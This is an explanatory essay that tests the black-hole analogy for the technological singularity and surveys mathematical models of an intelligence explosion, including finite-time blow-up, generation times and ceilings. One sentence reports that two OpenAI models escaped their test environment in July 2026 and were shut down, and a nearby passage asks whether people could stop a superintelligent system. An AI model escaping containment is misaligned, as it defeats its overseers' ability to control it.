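Schwarzschild's formula for distances seems to break down at the horizon, where r = r_s. It multiplies the square of a small radial step by 1/(1 − r_s/r), which becomes one divided by zero there. Hossenfelder notes that this confused many people at first. The problem comes from the coordinates. Longitude is similarly undefined at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet, but the ice there is ordinary, and a map with a different grid covers it smoothly. A physicist can likewise replace Schwarzschild's time coordinate t with v = ct + r + r_s ln(r/r_s − 1), which labels events by infalling light rays. The formula's time and radius terms then become −(1 − r_s/r)dv² + 2dv dr, in which nothing is infinite at the horizon.

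A more direct test is to calculate a quantity that doesn't depend on coordinates, such as the Kretschmann scalar, which measures the strength of curvature and here equals 12r_s²/r⁶.

| Distance from the centre, in Schwarzschild radii | Radial factor in Schwarzschild's coordinates | Curvature (horizon = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.56 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 0.94 |
| 1 (the horizon) | infinite | 1 |
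| 0.5 | −1 | 64 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 (the centre) | 0 | infinite |

The curvature passes through the horizon without incident and becomes infinite only at the centre, where no change of coordinates can help.

Suppose a woman falls into a black hole, flashing a light at every tick of her watch. People at a safe distance receive the flashes further and further apart. They never see her cross the horizon, because she seems to slow to a halt just above it, and her light soon becomes too faint and red to detect. She notices nothing unusual as she crosses, but no flash she sends after that can get out. General relativity also predicts a good deal about what happens to her next, including the longest she can last, which is πr_s/2c. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has the mass of about four million suns, that is roughly a minute. During that time she can still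 receive messages from outside, because the horizon only blocks signals going out.

Popular accounts of the technological singularity confuse singularities with event horizons. One that exasperated Hossenfelder likened the technological singularity to an event horizon because nobody can see past either. An event horizon limits what outsiders can observe, but physics still works there, and general relativity fails only at the singularity. She adds that a black hole without a singularity would still be a black hole, because the horizon defines it.

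In 1983, Vinge compared the technological singularity to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. The centre is the right comparison if the point is that a theory fails. Other writers introduced the confusion with the event horizon. According to *AI and the doomsday scenario*, an essay on the limits of machine intelligence, Elon Musk has repeatedly said that we are on the "event horizon of the singularity".

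### Where general relativity stops predicting

The most widely accepted criterion for a singularity in physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an incomplete path. This is a path through spacetime, such as that of a particle or an observer, that stops after a finite time and cannot be extended, even though the model of spacetime is already as large as it can be. Physicists don't define a singularity by infinity, even at the centre of a black hole. Infinite curvature often accompanies an incomplete path, but either can occur without the other. A singularity is also not a place, because if there were a point where the path ended, the path could continue through it. Similarly, the Big Bang's "time zero" is a label that belongs to no event. If cosmologists measured time on a logarithmic scale, the label would be "minus infinity", and nobody would expect to find an event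 there.

Physicists could once reasonably suspect that singularities came from assuming a perfectly spherical collapse, in which everything falls towards the same point. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved a theorem that needed no symmetry. He assumed that gravity was strong enough somewhere to make even the outward-pointing light rays from a closed surface converge. He also assumed that energy is never negative, so that gravity keeps focusing the rays, and that space is infinite and its state at one time determines what happens at all others. Under those conditions, at least one light ray must have an incomplete path.

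The theorem is a deep result, but it proves less than is often claimed. Landsman (2022) emphasises that even when all the assumptions hold, it does not prove that a black hole exists or will form. It also doesn't establish that forces become infinite. *AI and the doomsday scenario* therefore overstates the theorem by presenting it as proof that infinite tidal forces will inevitably tear apart anyone who crosses a horizon.

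Penrose tried to close the gap with the cosmic censorship conjecture, which holds that singularities in realistic conditions always form behind horizons. The known laws put no constraint on what might emerge from a "naked" singularity, one without a horizon. The philosopher John Earman suggested lost socks, or television sets showing a speech by Richard Nixon. A horizon would keep such disorder from affecting anyone outside. Several versions of the conjecture have run into counterexamples, and physicists still disagree about how to state it. In this argument the horizon protects predictability outside it, which is nearly the opposite of its role in discussions of AI. Seen from outside, a black hole that has settled down is among the most predictable objects known, because in the standard theory its mass, rotation and electric charge determine everything about it.

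The Cauchy horizon is a boundary in physics that resembles what people mean by a limit to prediction. In general relativity, a complete description of the universe at one moment normally determines what happens later. The standard solution for a rotating black hole contains an inner surface past which this is no longer true, because events there can depend on influences missing from that description. Nothing has to become infinite at that surface. Many physicists hope that it is unstable and would not survive inside a real black hole, where conditions are less symmetrical, but the question is open.

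Even a Cauchy horizon is a poor model for the future of AI. It limits what can be predicted even with perfect data and unlimited calculation, whereas technology forecasters have bad data and rough models, so they run into difficulty much sooner. Hossenfelder sees no reason to expect predictability to break down in principle in the coming decades, but she accepts that prediction could become impossible in practice, for instance because predicting an AI system might take something more powerful than that system.

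### Testing the analogy feature by feature

In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) traces the singularity metaphor to astrophysics and writes that an effective metaphor hides what is distracting and reveals what is essential. The black hole is a poor metaphor by that standard, though some parts of the comparison are better than others.

Infinity is the easiest part of the analogy to give up, since hardly anyone expects a real technology to become infinitely good. One of Hossenfelder's readers defended the word "singularity", arguing that if an equation for technological progress reaches infinity at a finite date, the theory of progress fails there, much as general relativity fails inside a black hole. She answered that an infinity in a theory "just means you've left its regime of applicability", and that she had been uncharitable to the word, not the idea. An infinity can also come from the choice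 of scale, as with the logarithmic label for the Big Bang, and the same can happen with measures of AI.

An event horizon has an exact location, but no local measurement can find it. Its definition refers to the whole future, so its location today depends on what falls into the black hole later. *AI and the doomsday scenario* describes this as the genius of Vinge's analogy, because people might likewise fail to notice that someone had created a self-improving superintelligence. The comparison is fair for a point of no return, which also depends on later events, but bad for superintelligence, a level of ability that people can test for. Unlike a horizon's location, the date of a technological transition may not be exact. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) contrasted a "hard takeoff", which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, with a "soft takeoff" over years, whose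 beginning and end people could dispute.

Escaping from a black hole is impossible because it would require travelling faster than light. According to the same essay, stopping a dangerous AI system would require only cutting its power, disconnecting the internet or destroying the computers. The essay calls the technological singularity "demonstrably avoidable", but that goes too far, because nobody has demonstrated that people could stop a superintelligent system able to anticipate the attempt. OpenAI did shut down the two models that escaped from their test environment in July 2026, but those were not superintelligent. The essay is still right that the obstacles differ in kind. Whether people can reverse a technological change depends on engineering and politics, and people can influence both. Irreversibility also has little to do with foresight. The invention of writing could not be undone,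 but that never prevented anyone from predicting what literate people would do.

All knowledge of the future is inferred from the past and present, so the lack of information from beyond a technological singularity does not by itself make forecasting impossible. Physicists also rely on inference to describe the inside of a black hole, which can never send a signal to an outside observer, and this works until close to the singularity. Showing that forecasting fails beyond a technological singularity would require an argument that inference itself fails there.

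A prediction horizon also moves forward with time, as the horizon at sea does for a ship, whereas an event horizon does not retreat from someone who approaches it. If the weather is predictable ten days ahead, each passing day makes one more day predictable. The limit can advance even while foresight is getting worse. If forecasters could see twenty years ahead in 2020 but only fifteen in 2030, their limit would still have moved from 2040 to 2045. For the limit to stay at a single date, as Vinge's "opaque wall" seems to, foresight would have to shrink by a year every year, until on the eve of the singularity nobody could forecast the next morning. That might happen in a sudden enough takeoff. In a slower one, people would continue to see some distance ahead, and anyone living after the transition would have a horizon of their own.

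The comparison with black holes is least apt on inevitability. Inside the event horizon, the singularity lies in the future, and a rocket can no more avoid it than stop moving forward in time. Outside the horizon, a spacecraft can orbit the black hole indefinitely. To claim that a technological singularity is inevitable in the same sense, one would have to show that humanity is already inside such a horizon, which no measurement could do. Vinge's own argument for inevitability relied on human competition, not on anything about black holes.

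By 2005 Vinge was calling the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely future unless a catastrophe prevented it. He suggested that it might not happen if the best achievable software improved only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only linear progress in what computers could do. For example, twenty doublings would make computers about a million times more powerful, but the software would improve by only twenty equal steps.

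### Whether to give up the word

Hossenfelder says mathematical and physical singularities have "nothing, really" to do with the technological one. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, a page by another critic, calls the term "an appalling mistake" because it suggests something that becomes infinite or can happen only once.

A philosophical argument takes this further and concludes that people should abandon the concept. It has the form of a trilemma:

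1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, or a metaphorical sense, or no sense at all.
2. If the sense is literal, the singularity is a mathematical artefact that appears in theories but probably never in nature.
3. If the sense is metaphorical, the evidence does not determine whether the hypothesis is true.
4. If the concept has no sense, then claims that a singularity is coming, or that people should prepare for one, are meaningless.

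It follows that the singularity is an artefact, or that the evidence leaves it undecided, or that talk about it is meaningless.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must lie in one of them. The example given for the second premise is water going down a drain. The water's speed stays finite, although a simple formula that makes speed inversely proportional to distance from the centre would make it infinite exactly over the hole. The example is correct, but the premise assumes that "literal" has to mean "mathematical". Words often acquire new literal senses, as "virus" did when people began using it for computer programs. Likewise, "the creation of minds smarter than people" is a literal description of an event that either will happen or won't.

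The third premise, that the data for accelerating trends fit an S-curve as well as an exponential, is stronger. It is a real problem for people who infer a singularity from those trends, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. But it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion never relied on a historical trend, and an S-curve could level off far above anything in human experience. Growth that eventually stops can still accompany a major transformation, as British coal production did during the industrial revolution.

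A defender might also take the intermediate position that a quantity can follow a hyperbola for a while without ever reaching infinity. Under the trilemma, anyone who takes the mathematics literally must then admit that the singularity never arrives. But if, as Ord argues, the curve only has to fit for a while, nothing important depends on the singularity arriving.

Vinge had already answered some of these complaints by 2005. He correctly noted that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". For example, the absolute value function |x| has a sharp corner at zero but is finite everywhere. An economy's output would have the same kind of corner if its growth rate jumped from 2 to 20 per cent a year. For him, the analogy with physics was that the rules change profoundly and that what lies beyond is "intrinsically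 less knowable" than what came before. Claiming that the future is less knowable is much more modest than claiming that it is unknowable, and easier to defend.

Sandberg warns that the word "singularity" also leads people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Almost no forecasts depend on a real quantity becoming infinite, so showing that this can't happen refutes almost none of them. There is a good case for using more precise terms, as Bostrom came to do, because they would reduce confusion, but they wouldn't change the forecasts.

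### The place where a model stops applying

Many physicists take a singularity as a sign that a theory is being applied to conditions it can't describe. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) goes further, arguing that singularities are artefacts of an incomplete description rather than physical things, and that the singularity theorems are theorems about incompleteness. Others accept general relativity's implication that paths through spacetime can end. A theory that combined gravity with quantum mechanics might settle the matter. Physicists commonly hope that it would remove the singularities, though some recent results make that seem less likely.

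Physicists usually treat a singularity as a sign that their model is flawed. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. Calculations showed that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, at which point the attraction would become infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and after a few decades of work they developed quantum theory. Hut thinks that predictions of a technological singularity deserve the same treatment.

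Probably the most useful lesson from the physics is that a singularity in a model of progress gives a latest date by which the model must have failed. It does not show how much earlier the model will fail or what will replace it. Many models also fail without a singularity. Hut's technological example, Moore's law, is exponential, so its formula gives a finite answer for every date, including dates long after transistors can shrink no further.

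A model can fail because it was always wrong or because the world has changed. The planetary model of the atom was always wrong, since it predicted that electrons would crash into the nucleus, yet matter is stable. A technological singularity needs the second kind of failure, in which a model describes the world well until the world starts to behave differently. A forecaster cannot tell from the infinity alone which kind of failure it indicates. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, interpret singularities in growth data as signs of an abrupt change of regime, but the data might equally indicate only a slowdown.

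Phase transitions are the clearest examples of real changes of regime. Water expands by about a hundredth of one per cent as it cools from 4 °C to 0 °C, then by about nine per cent when it freezes. Nobody could extrapolate the second figure from the first, but anyone who has seen water freeze can predict that it will expand, so the surprise depends partly on what the forecaster knows. For AI, the closest precedents are earlier transitions, such as the appearance of multicellular life or of human societies. Sandberg thinks these could provide some data by analogy, but he warns that such a transition is not even well defined without a detailed model of the system's parts.

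In his 1993 essay Vinge also used an image from the physics of gases. Radical ideas had once taken decades to become familiar, he wrote, but now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. Like a shock wave, "the Singularity moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed". Sound travels ahead of a slow aircraft, so the air in front starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. When the aircraft flies faster than sound, the air ahead stays undisturbed until it changes abruptly at the shock. Societies similarly adjust to an invention partly because news of it arrives before most of its effects. If the effects arrived first, the change might well feel like a shock, even though both speeds would still be finite. This seems a better image than the black hole, because it compares two rates that people could at least try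 to measure.

Shocks also show that prediction can continue past a singularity. If the back of a wave moves at one metre per second towards a stationary front one metre ahead, with the speed falling evenly in between, the back catches up after one second. The slope of the wave then becomes infinite, although nothing has moved faster than one metre per second. The equation for smooth flow fails at that point, but physicists can work out how the shock travels from the principles behind the equation, such as the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. In the simplest version of this example, the shock moves at half a metre per second. In *Classical Euler flows generate the strong Guderley imploding shock wave*, Cialdea, Shkoller and Vicol proved a much harder result of this kind for a gas collapsing towards a point. The flow stays smooth until a first singular time, when a unique shock begins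 to develop. The shock is weak at first, and they can follow it until it implodes at the centre.

They could do this because they knew which laws still held after the smooth description failed. AI forecasters know a few such laws, including the speed-of-light limit on expansion into space. But they have nothing like conservation of momentum for economies or governments, so they cannot calculate what comes after a break in the same way.

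## When growth equations reach infinity in finite time

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion are based on one relation, between how capable AI already is and how fast it improves. Depending on the form of this relation, the resulting curve either stays finite at every date or becomes infinite at a calculable date. The two kinds of curve can look almost identical over any observed period.

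### The exponent that decides

Let A be some measure of AI capability. The standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the pace and r describes the returns. If r = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if r is above 1 it improves more than twice as fast. Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives, for every r except 1,

A^(1 − r) = A₀^(1 − r) + (1 − r)kt

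With r below 1, the right-hand side rises forever and A grows as a power of time, for example linearly if r = 0 and as the square of time if r = ½. With r = 1 the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt). With r above 1, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

T = 1/[(r − 1)kA₀^(r − 1)]

The power 1 − r is then negative, so the left-hand side can reach zero only if A becomes infinite, which therefore happens at date T.

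The term kA₀^(r − 1) is the growth rate at the start, so a forecaster can calculate the date of the blow-up from that rate and r alone. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, the blow-up comes after 10 years with r = 2, after 20 with r = 1.5, after 100 with r = 1.1 and after 1,000 with r = 1.01. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity, then found that any exponent above 1 would do. Lowering the exponent delays the blow-up but does not prevent it until the exponent reaches 1.

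Sandberg recounts that some growth economists accept only r = 1. They reject exponents above 1 because they regard infinite knowledge in finite time as impossible, and dislike exponents below 1 because knowledge traced backwards then reaches zero at a finite date in the past. Sandberg objects that such an abstract model need not hold for all time.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

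Nothing guarantees that the returns to capability follow a power law. Ord therefore starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The curve reaches infinity in finite time only if this integral converges, and the integral's value gives the time when this happens.

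Growth outruns every exponential under a weaker condition, that f(A)/A rises without limit. For power laws, this is equivalent to the condition for reaching infinity in finite time, but that isn't true in general. For example, if f(A) = A log A, with natural logarithms, the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper bound, so A never becomes infinite. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

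The table gives the time that four equations need to climb from A = 2 to various heights.

| dA/dt | To 2^10 (about 1,000) | To 2^100 | To 2^1000 | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 68.6 | 692 | never |
| A log A | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | never |
| A (log A)² | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| A² | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Under A log A, capability passes a number with more than 300 digits before time 7, so it would make no practical difference that it was still finite. Moravec had already found this border between finite and infinite growth in 2003. He showed that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, while multiplying A log A by the logarithm of the logarithm, and then by further nested logarithms, gets closer to a singularity without reaching one.

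In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil thought the A log A form more plausible than any exponent above 1. He gave the internet as an example, suggesting that its value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value is n log n. Ord independently made a similar argument. If each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another, their combined progress follows A log A. He still considers this a narrow case, since any tendency for researchers to duplicate work, or for ideas to become harder to find, could easily make progress follow a different curve.

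### Machines that speed up their own development

The first detailed model of this kind is nearly as old as the personal computer. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that machines had become as good as computer scientists and that people kept buying more of them. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, starting at 1. The community grows at the rate Rx, where R is annual spending and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The growth rate of x is in turn proportional to c, with the constant a chosen so that the original community would double x every four years. Combining the two gives

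dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c is squared, any positive amount of spending leads to infinity. If R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the blow-up comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth it comes after about 21 and a half years, which is less than five times as long as with R = 1.

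In the 11-year case, the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold and about one more year to grow tenfold again. The growth from a hundredfold to infinity happens in the last six weeks. Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this one usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. He thought the most doubtful assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past falls had depended on a succession of new technologies, and for those not yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

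Writers often credit Solomonoff with a simpler argument that doesn't appear in his essay in that form. David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) quotes it from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and machines of human ability take over the work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings.

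Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He then combines them, supposing that each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent. Both quantities become infinite after four years, but speed grows much faster. Two minutes before the four years are up, after 20 generations, the machines are about a million times as fast as at the start and less than seven times as intelligent. Without the speedup, gaining 10 per cent every two years, they would take more than 14 years to double their intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out reaching infinity. He thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence far beyond ours, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

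Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, kept human researchers in the model. He assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in ordinary Moore's law. If computers also add knowledge, in proportion to their speed, growth looks like Moore's law for a long time and then speed becomes infinite. If speed would double every two years without this feedback, then 14 years before the singularity it is still within 1 per cent of its no-feedback level, so someone extrapolating from the early record would have no hint of the singularity. When computers contribute as much as people, the singularity is two years away.

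Moravec soon decided that his assumption was too optimistic, because discoveries often make earlier ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. He then tried weaker assumptions. Growth is exponential if total computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, but if it rises with the square of knowledge, because computers become both faster and more numerous, growth again reaches infinity in finite time.

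### AI as the research workforce

Recent models start from the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in which technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive because the easy ideas are found first. If L is fixed, the exponent on A is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed past exponential growth to the growing number of people.

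AI changes the equation because software can supply the researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing, and let C be the amount of computing devoted to research. Then L = CA, and substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing held constant, this is the standard equation again with r = 1 + λ − β. A blow-up occurs if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the work. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r = 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take less than eight years in total. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last and there is no blow-up.

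Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but growth rates from past research give some information about their ratio. In Jones's equation, if the research workforce grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If the workforce grew by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 30 per cent, the ratio would be 1.5 and an explosion would be possible.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems that could do all of AI research. Based on evidence of how quickly research effort has improved algorithms, they conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even if nobody built more chips. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from human researchers over a limited period, and an explosion would require similar returns to hold across a much larger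 range. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models how large the initial speed-up would be and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same set of estimates, published by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, so their agreement about the returns should not count as two independent findings.

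Eth and Davidson also consider two practical obstacles. Training an AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires a lot of computing power. They respond that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so each could get faster as the explosion went on.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the model to a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are stronger than diminishing returns, so software's own loop doesn't have to be strong enough by itself. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, they fully automated software research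 and automated 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks, tasks that hold up everything else until a machine can do them, do not prevent a singularity if tasks are automated fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated and does not estimate when that will happen.

All these results call for caution. Ord points out that a model whose A is efficiency describes a rapidly growing supply of labour, not strictly an explosion of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also make themselves smarter. Economists also disagree about Jones's equation itself. Research effort has had to keep growing to sustain steady improvement in individual products, which many take as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But *Second-wave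 endogenous growth models and automation* reports a rival explanation, in which a growing population also creates more product lines, and entrepreneurs replace a product when it becomes too hard to improve. Its author worries that the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good, has relied too much on Jones's version, partly because Jones happens to have long been interested in AI.

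### The time needed to go round the loop

Ord's main objection to these models is that they treat feedback as continuous. In a differential equation, each tiny improvement immediately contributes to the next. But an AI system has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

For example, if A starts at 2 and grows according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite at t = 0.5. If the gain of A² instead arrives only at the end of each cycle, and a cycle takes one unit of time, A is only 6 at t = 1. It then reaches 42, 1,806 and more than three million over the next three cycles. This growth is extremely fast, roughly doubly exponential, but A is finite after every cycle.

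Shorter cycles bring the step-by-step calculation closer to the continuous equation, but the two still disagree. If each cycle takes a tenth of a unit of time and adds a tenth as much, A is about 8 at t = 0.5 and about a million at t = 1. Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also grows in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Engineers can safely ignore steps that short, but a step in AI development may last months or years.

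No fixed cycle length can produce a singularity, however much each cycle adds, because only finitely many cycles fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires the cycles themselves to become shorter. Ord's theorem states exactly how much shorter. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times, added up over infinitely many cycles, have a finite total;
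- the gains in capability, added up over the same cycles, exceed every finite level.

Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains make a finite sum. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below that total no matter how many cycles there are. If both conditions hold, all the cycles finish before a certain date, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

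Neither condition can compensate for a failure of the other. Suppose one system takes 1/n units of time to complete its nth cycle and multiplies its capability by 2^A each time. It never reaches a singularity, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total. Suppose a second system takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to its capability. Its cycle times do have a finite total, so its capability becomes infinite at about time 100.6. If both start with a capability of 1, then after four cycles, a little past time 2, the first system's capability is a number with 620 digits, while the second's is about 3. Whether a growth curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous or disruptive the growth would be.

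The halving series that Chalmers quotes satisfies the theorem, because its generation times shrink toward zero and add up to four years. Real generation times seem unlikely to shrink this way. Feedback loops in AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. Improving the software that manages how a model works through a task can take seconds, while a better training method takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Ord argues that each very short loop improves only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. Running many loops in parallel doesn't avoid the problem, because progress can compound only as often as one improvement builds on another.

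If no generation in Chalmers's combined model can take less than a week, the first seven generations pass almost as before, in just under four years, and leave the machines about twice as intelligent as at the start. After that, a new generation appears every week, each 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, which multiplies intelligence by about 140 in the next year. Intelligence no longer reaches infinity in finite time, but it still grows fast enough to cause upheaval. Ord makes a similar point about a much milder case, in which AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

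### Ceilings, floors and physical bounds

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can grow, but other limits apply to capability itself. The simplest way to include one is to subtract a damping term, as the logistic equation does. If A is capability, the equation dA/dt = A² − A⁴/K levels off where A equals the square root of K. If K is a trillion, the ceiling is one million. At a capability of 100,000, growth is still only 1 per cent slower than it would be without the ceiling. Someone who had measured capability rising from 2 to 100,000 with slightly noisy instruments would see no sign that it was about to level off.

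Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. A civilisation with one star has limited energy. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each impose limits well below what physics allows. An explosion might stall even earlier because of flaws in the AI that started it. There is no particular reason to think an explosion would stop only at the highest of these ceilings, though people who discuss the aftermath often assume this when they imagine a perfectly rational, nearly omniscient mind. Two explosions might also stop at very different levels.

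Putting a floor under generation time and a ceiling over capability, Ord describes an explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster, machine pace.
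4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

If each cycle doubles capability, shortening the cycle from a year to a month raises growth from twofold a year to about 4,000-fold. Suppose that the first cycle takes 12 months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the last. Extending that pattern fits infinitely many cycles into 120 months, so a forecaster would predict a singularity at month 120. But if no cycle can take less than a month, the pattern ends at about month 110, after 24 doublings. The forecast would be accurate for nine years, then fail ten months before the predicted date. Ord considers exponential growth at machine pace quite plausible, but the sequence depends on each cycle improving capability by a constant factor, which nobody has established.

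In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to tie such limits to quantities that data centre operators already record, including electrical power, cooling, memory and bandwidth. One of their bounds comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre drawing a gigawatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Such a cap rules out a blow-up only if the improvement from each unit of computing does not rise too quickly with capability, and the test is again whether the integral diverges. Real computers erase far fewer bits per joule than the bound allows, so it supports the claim that growth must stay finite much better than any claim about when growth will slow down.

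They model capital in the same way, with growth from reinvestment and losses from depreciation and the cost of deploying AI. In their model, this financial loop can cause a singularity only if reinvestment rises more than proportionally with capital and capital is already above a critical level. If reinvestment is only proportional to capital, capital grows exponentially at most. They also propose controls, such as caps on power and evaluations that a system must pass before development continues, and work out when these would guarantee that capability stays bounded.

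### Infinite on one scale and finite on another

All of this depends on what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by 78 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. The two descriptions are equally correct, so whether AI is improving exponentially, or faster than exponentially, can depend on the choice of units.

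A blow-up is less sensitive to this choice of scale. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two cannot create or remove a singularity. However, a singularity can disappear on a scale with a maximum. A system that fails one task in 100 averages 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails one in 1,000 averages 1,000. If it stops failing altogether, that number becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the false singularity at a black hole's horizon, which comes from the coordinates. He warns that METR's time horizon is similar, since an infinite value would mean perfect performance on a fairly narrow set of computer tasks and would not imply unlimited intelligence.

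Jafari and colleagues' standard scale measures capability by how far a system's errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. If the minimum really is irreducible, the scale has a highest possible value, so capability measured on it can never become infinite. Their results about growth reaching infinity in finite time would then require a different measure of capability.

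### What a finite record can establish

The blow-up condition depends on an integral that extends to infinity, but records of AI progress cover only a finite range. Ord concludes that such data can neither confirm nor rule out that growth is heading for a singularity unless a forecaster assumes a particular form for f.

Two examples show that a good fit to past growth doesn't establish whether growth will reach infinity in finite time. Suppose that capability, A, grows at a rate dA/dt equal to A² until A reaches 1,000, and 1,000A from then on. Every measurement before the switch fits a hyperbola exactly, but growth then becomes exponential and A never reaches infinity in finite time. Now suppose that dA/dt equals A until A reaches one million, and A²/1,000,000 from then on. Starting from 1, capability grows exponentially for almost 14 units of time, then reaches infinity one unit later. In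 both cases, the rate of improvement does not jump at the switch.

This is a problem for the test that Jafari and colleagues recommend, which estimates from recent data how much faster AI improves when its capability rises by 1 per cent. If the figure is above 1 per cent, they regard a runaway as possible; otherwise they regard the system as safe. The test is reasonable as a warning, but its assurance of safety is valid only while the figure stays at or below 1 per cent, and past data don't guarantee that it will. Ord accepts such measurements as limited evidence and would also look at whether the figure is rising or falling.

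Accelerating growth is not sufficient evidence of a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI, A, grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Under the usual power-law model, this would count as hyperbolic growth. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

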